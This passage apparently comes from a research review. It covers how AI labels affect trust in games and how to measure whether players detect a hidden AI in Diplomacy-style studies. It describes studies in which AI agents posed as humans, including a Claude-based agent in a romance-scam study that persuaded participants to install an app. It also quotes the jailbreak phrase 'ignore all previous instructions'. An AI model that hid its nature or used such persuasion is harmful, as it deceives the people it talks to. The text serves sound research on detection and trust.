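| Effect of the AI label | 18% lower earnings | About 10 points less cooperation | Fewer choices at first, more later | Less than 5 tokens out of 100 |
| What players believed | 9.2% doubted the AI labels | Not reported in the main article | Told that some candidates might be bots | 18.6% doubted the group's make-up |

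Repetition alone can't explain the differences, since the penalty lasted for 50 rounds in one experiment and reversed within ten in another. What people could learn during those rounds matters more. In Jiang and colleagues' games, the bots returned almost 8 points more than people did, and the icons let selectors connect the extra points with the bots. In Godazgar and colleagues' experiment, the players labelled AI were ordinary people, so experience gave participants no reason to start preferring them. In the prisoner's dilemma, people who defected on the bot from the start saw less cooperation from it.

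*Bounded Normative Equivalence* probably found no penalty because its feedback showed participants only group totals. The paper also suggests that a human majority may have protected the player labelled AI. The bargaining results count against this, since the gap was £0.223 a round in groups with a human majority and £0.117 in groups with an AI majority. A human majority may protect an AI only if people can't single it out, and may otherwise harm it.

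The effect of text messages is the least certain. Only Jiang and colleagues let people exchange messages, and people were still reluctant to choose labelled bots at first. But the exchange was only one question and one reply, far fewer than the hundred or so messages Cicero sent in a game. A single exchange raised cooperation with the chatbot in *Playing Against the Machine*, but that study didn't isolate the effect of the label. An experiment that varied both the label and whether players could exchange messages could show whether talking reduces the penalty.

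People may also suspect a bot when researchers tell them nothing. At the end of Jiang and colleagues' first study, 55 percent of participants in the all-human groups thought that at least one player had been a bot, compared with 83 percent in the mixed groups. Leaving a partner unlabelled is therefore not the same as labelling them human. Suspecting that there is a bot somewhere in the group may damage trust less than knowing which player it is. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which people became less trusting and cooperative when they knew an AI was making a partner's decisions, but behaved normally when they were unsure. If that holds in negotiation games, telling players that some games include an AI would distort trust much less than telling them which player is the AI.

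### What to expect in a negotiation game

Diplomacy players can single out one opponent, so if they knew which player was the AI, they would probably make it worse offers at first. Any improvement would depend on how well the AI kept its promises and whether anyone risked relying on it long enough to find out.

Hiding the AI will probably harm well-placed trust less in Diplomacy than it did in Jiang and colleagues' games. Their selectors met new candidates every round, so without a label they couldn't connect one bot's behaviour with the next bot's. A Diplomacy player deals with the same Turkey throughout the game and can learn that Turkey keeps its word without knowing whether an AI is playing it. The problem returns if people play several games under new names, as in Cicero's league. A player whom Cicero betrayed in one game might then become warier of human opponents in the next.

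Researchers can separate first impressions from learning by analysing the first promise each player receives from the AI separately from later ones. The recipient knows almost nothing yet about how the AI behaves, so a difference in trust between games with and without a label mostly reflects the label. If the difference shrinks over later promises, players are learning from the AI's conduct. If it stays the same even though the AI keeps its promises, the label is influencing players more than the AI's conduct is.

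Wongkamjan and colleagues have data for a rougher version of this test, because their players guessed during the game which opponents were human. They could compare how often players marked Cicero's messages as lies when they thought it was human and when they thought it was a bot. A difference wouldn't prove that the belief caused the suspicion, because one strange message can make a player suspect both a bot and a lie. They could reduce this problem by using only guesses made before the messages in question and comparing players whom Cicero had treated similarly up to that point.

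## Measuring whether people notice the AI

Suppose a player finds Turkey's messages a little odd and puts it down to tiredness or poor English. After the game, a researcher asks which opponent was an AI, and the player names Turkey because the question suggests a new explanation for the odd messages. This is prompted detection. It shows that Turkey's messages contained clues, but not that the player had any spontaneous suspicion during the game, when it could have changed how they played.

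Researchers need to measure both spontaneous suspicion and prompted detection, because an AI can do very well on one measure and badly on the other. They can use spontaneous suspicion to check whether the concealment worked, and so whether their results on trust come from people who took the AI for a person. Prompted detection measures how well the AI's messages pass as human when someone is looking for a machine.

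### A week of chat with a hidden AI

Gressel and colleagues found a large gap of this kind in their romance-scam study, which used private one-to-one chats and had no game to win. The 22 participants had agreed to a study of how people form relationships online, knowing that the researchers would not disclose everything beforehand. For seven days, they spent at least 15 minutes a day chatting with each of two partners on WhatsApp. The researchers told them that both partners were people, but one was the Claude-based agent.

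During the week, some participants briefly doubted that this partner was human, usually because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them dismissed the doubt. The agent forgot one participant's name and once introduced itself again, but participants accepted excuses such as being forgetful that day. Mail.ru, summarising a report in Wired, writes that only one participant worked out unaided that the partner was a chatbot. The paper doesn't give this count, and its questionnaire has no question about suspicion before the message that reveals the AI, so any such figure depends on what participants volunteered.

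The researchers then told participants that one partner had been an AI and asked which. Twenty of the 22 chose correctly. Guessing between two partners would produce about 11 correct answers on average, and the chance of guessing 20 or more correctly is roughly 1 in 16,500.

Gressel and colleagues attribute this mainly to hindsight bias, in which people who learn an outcome reinterpret earlier events as signs of it. That can explain why the answer felt obvious afterwards, but not why people chose the right partner, since someone with no useful evidence would be as likely to reinterpret the wrong partner's messages. The participants must already have had clues. Being told about the AI gave them a reason to use those clues and made the task easier, because they only had to decide which partner seemed less human.

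The announcement's wording may also have helped participants identify the AI. It described the AI as "designed to build trust", which fit the warmer of the two partners. Participants had rated the AI higher for overall trust (p = .007), and especially for emotional trust (p = .004). The difference in reliability was not significant (p = .076). Mail.ru reports average trust ratings of 3.78 out of 5 for the AI and 3.31 for the human partners.

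On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. About ten participants (46 percent) installed the AI's app, and about four (18 percent) installed the human partner's. Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant but give no p-value. Because everyone had both partners, significance depends on how many people installed only one of the apps. If all four who installed the human partner's app also installed the AI's, an exact test gives p = .03. If one of the four didn't, p = .07.

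The two requests also differed. The human partners recommended a puzzle app, while the AI recommended a productivity app that its character had supposedly been helping a friend improve. The human partners were people from the lead researcher's university who had six hours of training and chatted as part of their regular work, so they weren't experienced scammers. Participants sent 70 to 80 percent of their messages to the AI, which had unlimited time for them and restarted the conversation when they fell silent. Some of the extra trust may therefore be a response to the attention they received.

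Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, which the researchers attributed to lack of time or interest. Someone who found a partner odd might have given the same reason. The study is good evidence that people can chat with an AI for a week without acting on the clues they have, but weak evidence about how much more persuasive an AI is than a person. It can't show what would happen among seven players who have reasons to distrust each other.

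### What to ask at the end of a game

A question about AI tells players that an AI was possible, and they can't forget that when they answer the next question. Researchers should therefore start with questions that don't mention it, on separate screens that players can't go back to:

1. How would you describe each of your six opponents?
2. Did anything about any of them seem unusual? If so, what was it, when did you notice it, and did you do anything about it?
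3. What do you think this study was about?
4. How likely is it, from 0 to 100 percent, that each opponent was a computer program?
5. If one of your opponents had been an AI, which would it most likely have been, and why?

A player counts as spontaneously suspicious only if they mention AI in answer to the first three questions. Two people who don't know which games included an AI should read these answers, because "Turkey was a bit robotic" may be a joke, an insult or a real doubt. Players should rate their trust before the second question, since being asked about unusual behaviour could lower their ratings.

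The last question is hypothetical so that researchers can ask it truthfully after every game, including those with seven human players. Researchers need those all-human games as a baseline. If 35 percent of players in games with an AI rate some opponent as more likely a program than not, and 25 percent do in all-human games, most of the suspicion would have arisen without any AI. In Jiang and colleagues' study, more than half of the participants suspected a bot in groups that had none.

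Players eliminated early should answer the questions immediately, before hearing what the other players thought. Someone who has answered the questions once will look for an AI in the next game, which is another reason to rely on each person's first game.

Researchers can also search the messages for suspicions that players raise unprompted, but as in Cicero's league, a lack of accusations is weak evidence that nobody suspected an AI. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), interrogators knew that one of their two chat partners was a machine and had to identify the human, yet they asked directly whether a partner was human in only 19 percent of games. Diplomacy players, who have other things to discuss, will surely ask less often.

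### Hits, false alarms and d-prime

If each player has to name which of six opponents is the AI, a random guess is right one time in six. In 40 games with six people each, random guessing would get about 40 of the 240 answers right. As with trust ratings, answers from the same game aren't independent.

Detection rates aren't directly comparable when people choose among different numbers of options. Gressel and colleagues' participants picked the AI out of two partners 91 percent of the time. On the usual statistical assumptions, they would pick it out of six about 73 percent of the time.

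If players instead judge each opponent separately as human or AI, the simplest score, the share of correct judgements, can be very misleading. When one of six opponents is an AI, a player who calls all six human is right 83 percent of the time without detecting anything. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with either a person or a bot. They were right in 68 percent of games overall but in only 60 percent of games with a bot, so they must have done better than 68 percent with human partners.

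It is better to report two rates. The *hit rate* is the share of AI opponents that players call AIs, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of human opponents that they call AIs. A measure called *d-prime* combines them:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The function $z$ turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, $z(50\%)=0$ and $z(84\%)\approx1$. If players label people "AI" as often as they label AIs "AI", d-prime is zero, whether they use the label often or rarely. D-prime rises as players get better at telling AIs from people.

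In an invented example, 100 players who received no warning about AI and 100 who did each judge six opponents, one of them an AI:

| | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| AI opponents called AI | 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Human opponents called AI | 50 of 500 | 125 of 500 |
| Accusations that were right | 55% | 39% |
| d-prime | 1.53 | 1.52 |

Warned and unwarned players were equally able to tell AIs from people, but the warned players were readier to accuse. They therefore caught more AIs, and more of their accusations were wrong. Reporting only the hit rate would wrongly suggest that the warning made players better at telling them apart.

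*Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports real results that are easy to misread for a similar reason. In a test where interrogators talked to one partner at a time, they judged GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to be human 54 percent of the time and real people to be human 67 percent of the time. The first figure alone looks like guessing, but together they give a hit rate of 46 percent (GPT-4 judged to be an AI) and a false-alarm rate of 33 percent (real people judged to be an AI). The resulting d-prime is 0.34, which is low but above zero. The interrogators judged ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to be human 22 percent of the time, which gives a d-prime of 1.2.

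D-prime is difficult to use in small studies because $z$ is infinite when a rate is 0 or 100 percent. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to each count before calculating the rates. Another problem is that people who judge several partners may learn from one to the next. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) avoided this by taking a single judgement from each participant, which required 1,904 people for one comparison and 1,920 for another.

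### What an F-score of 0.81 means

By the end of the games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran, players had an average F-score of 0.81 for identifying Cicero. The formula combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A typical player in these games had six opponents, about four of them Ciceros. If the player calls all six bots, precision is 4/6 and recall is 1, so

$$F = \frac{2 \times 0.667 \times 1}{0.667 + 1} = 0.80$$

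Someone who never read a message could score almost as well as the players did.

This result changes little when the number of bots varies between games. A player who calls everyone a bot scores 0.67 against three Ciceros, 0.80 against four and 0.91 against five. The 24 games had 69 human seats in total, so the average score must fall between 0.76 and 0.81, whether researchers average the players' scores or pool all the guesses.

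The calculation above assumes that 0.81 is the score for finding Ciceros, which is the natural reading of an F-score for identifying Cicero. If it were instead the score for finding the human players, or the average of the scores for both groups, nobody could get above about 0.5 by ignoring the messages, so 0.81 would be strong evidence that players could recognise Cicero.

On the natural reading, even the improvement during the game is less informative than it looks. The average began at 0.58, but a player who tosses a coin for each opponent scores about 0.57. Players who began by guessing and ended by calling nearly everyone a bot would produce the same rise without learning to tell Cicero from a person. Players with real ability could produce it too:

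| How a player labels opponents | Ciceros called bots | People called bots | F-score | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0.57 | 0 |
| Calls everyone a bot | 100% | 100% | 0.80 | No ability shown |
| Judges fairly well | 75% | 20% | 0.81 | 1.5 |

Players probably recognised Cicero to some extent. They lied to it more than to human players and marked more of its messages as lies, so they were responding to some difference, though perhaps to how it played rather than to the fact that it was a program. But the F-score alone doesn't show that they could usually identify it, so there is less reason to think they distrusted Cicero because they knew what it was. Wongkamjan and colleagues could settle this by calculating hit and false-alarm rates from the guesses they collected.

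### Pupils hunting for AI doubles

The pupils in *Detecting AI Impostors* knew from the start that they were playing with AI doubles of themselves. Each double ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The double first decided whether to answer a message, then drafted a reply, and then rewrote it in its pupil's style. The pupils voted after each 100-second round of chat.

On the first day, 79.3 percent of the pupils' votes were for bots. On the second, 86.7 percent were, even though the bots had more information about the pupils and wrote more like them. The improvement was not significant in a simple comparison (p = .10), but it was in a statistical model that allowed for differences between pupils and game situations.

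Even the first day's figure is weaker evidence that pupils could spot the bots than it seems. With three pupils and three bots, a pupil guessing at random in the first vote would pick a bot 60 percent of the time, because three of the other five participants are bots. Pupils could also easily recognise their own double, which claimed to be them, and vote for it without knowing which of the others were bots. The researchers acknowledge that pupils could copy each other's votes.

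Two researchers who later read the full transcripts at leisure identified the bots about 92 percent of the time on both days. Many of the clues that pupils missed were therefore in the text, and the pupils may have lacked the time or experience to find them. The researchers also warn that their game biased pupils towards suspecting AI, whereas people online usually assume they are talking to a person. The study measured how well pupils detect bots when they are looking for them, but not whether they would have started looking on their own.

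### Interrogators who chose the machine

Jones and Bergen used a *three-party Turing test*, in which an interrogator chats with a person and a machine at the same time and has to say which is the person. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Conversations lasted up to five minutes, and the analysis covers 1,023 games. The share in which interrogators chose the machine as the human was:

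| System | All interrogators |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without one | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without one | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

The persona was an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Jones and Bergen conclude that both models pass the test when given this persona, because interrogators couldn't reliably identify the human. If interrogators had been unable to tell GPT-4.5 from a person, they would have chosen each as the human about half the time. They chose GPT-4.5 almost three times as often as the person, so they noticed a consistent difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it. People who learned what they were getting wrong might quickly become good at spotting this model.

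For every system, the students chose the machine less often than the Prolific participants did. With Llama and the persona, the students chose it 45 percent of the time and the Prolific participants 65 percent, possibly because the students were talking to others from their own university and had more in common to ask about. Members of a Diplomacy league also share a history, so they may be harder to fool than strangers recruited for one game.

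Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, followed Turing's original instructions as closely as they could and got a very different result. Only one participant mistook the machine, based on GPT-4, for the person. The paper concludes that claims about language models passing the test are premature. That conclusion fits the model they tested, but it doesn't refute Jones and Bergen, whose interrogators also usually caught GPT-4o when it had no persona. All of these models are now old, and the tests show that the result depends heavily on the model, its instructions and the conditions of the conversation, so a negotiation study can't rely on a detection rate from any of these tests.

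### Which clues worked

People often relied on clues that weren't very useful. In Jones and Bergen's games, interrogators most often made small talk (61 percent of games) or asked about opinions, feelings and experiences (50 percent). Questions about human experiences and the weather were among the least effective. Interrogators most often based their verdicts on writing style, such as a typo, but typos and slang are easy to imitate. Gressel and colleagues' software added small typos, and the AI doubles copied pupils' spelling, including the extra letters one pupil put in "Lebron".

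Interrogators did best when they wrote something bizarre to see how the partner would react, or tried a *jailbreak*, a message such as "ignore all previous instructions" that is meant to make a model abandon its role. Few used either approach, and those who did may have already known more about language models, which could partly explain their success. Interrogators also tended to be right when they based their verdict on how a partner handled questions, or on the partner not knowing something any AI would know. Participants in the romance-scam study noticed the opposite, that a partner knew too much, but then accepted an innocent explanation.

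The pupils gradually turned to questions that only someone in the room could answer, such as the colour of the wall. The share of messages that exploited what the bots couldn't know rose from 3 percent on the first day to 15 percent on the second, and the share that coordinated votes rose from 13 to 24 percent. One pupil told the others not to answer questions, to see who would answer anyway. Another asked how many people were in the chat, and a bot said six, though only three were human. Accuracy rose over the same period, which suggests these tricks helped, but the pupils had also had more practice.

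Online Diplomacy players can check whether another player is an AI by asking about an agreement from three turns ago, or by sending an absurd proposal to see if the other player takes it seriously. They can also try a jailbreak, so researchers should test the agent against common jailbreaks before the first game. If one works, a single message can reveal the AI, and the result will reflect one player's trick rather than how human the agent seemed to everyone else.

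When players explain why they suspected an opponent, researchers should check how often each reason led to the right answer. If players accuse as many people as AIs for being brief and polite, they are relying on a stereotype about machines that doesn't help them identify one. The all-human games also show which human habits players mistake for signs of a program.

### Undetected does not mean socially skilled

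An agent that sends one short message per turn may go unnoticed because it gives people almost nothing to judge, but it could be useless as an ally. Going undetected also depends on how much time the other players have and what they expect, which have nothing to do with the agent's skill.

Jones and Bergen's results show that instructions alone can greatly change how often people detect an AI. GPT-4.5 convinced twice as many interrogators that it was human when it was told to adopt a persona, but nothing suggests that the persona would make it better at judging whom to trust or when to offer a deal. An agent can also do well without passing as human, as the Mafia agent in *Time to Talk* did when it won about as often as people.

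To measure social skill, researchers need to look at the agent's influence on other players. In *Helmsman of the Masses?*, Du and Zhang (2024) studied this influence using a version of Werewolf in which players elect a Sheriff, who decides the speaking order and sums up the discussion before the vote. They separately measured how reliable the other players considered the Sheriff and how much the Sheriff changed their votes. They found that few language models were capable of this kind of leadership. That finding is now out of date, but the measures would still work with a hidden AI. A negotiation study could record each player's planned vote or orders before and after the AI speaks.

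Researchers should make the same measurements for the people who take the AI's seat in the comparison games. An AI passes if players suspect it no more often than they suspect those people, within a margin set beforehand. Matching those people's social skill is a separate result, which requires the AI to change as many of the other players' plans and win as much support as they do.

Researchers can use players' answers about when they first became suspicious to test whether suspicion reduces the AI's influence. If the AI plays Turkey, and England supported it in most turns before suspecting it but rarely afterwards, suspicion may have reduced that support. But Turkey may also have betrayed England in the turn when the suspicion began, which would explain both the suspicion and the lost support. Researchers can check this by measuring how much support human players lost after similar betrayals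 when nobody took them for a program.
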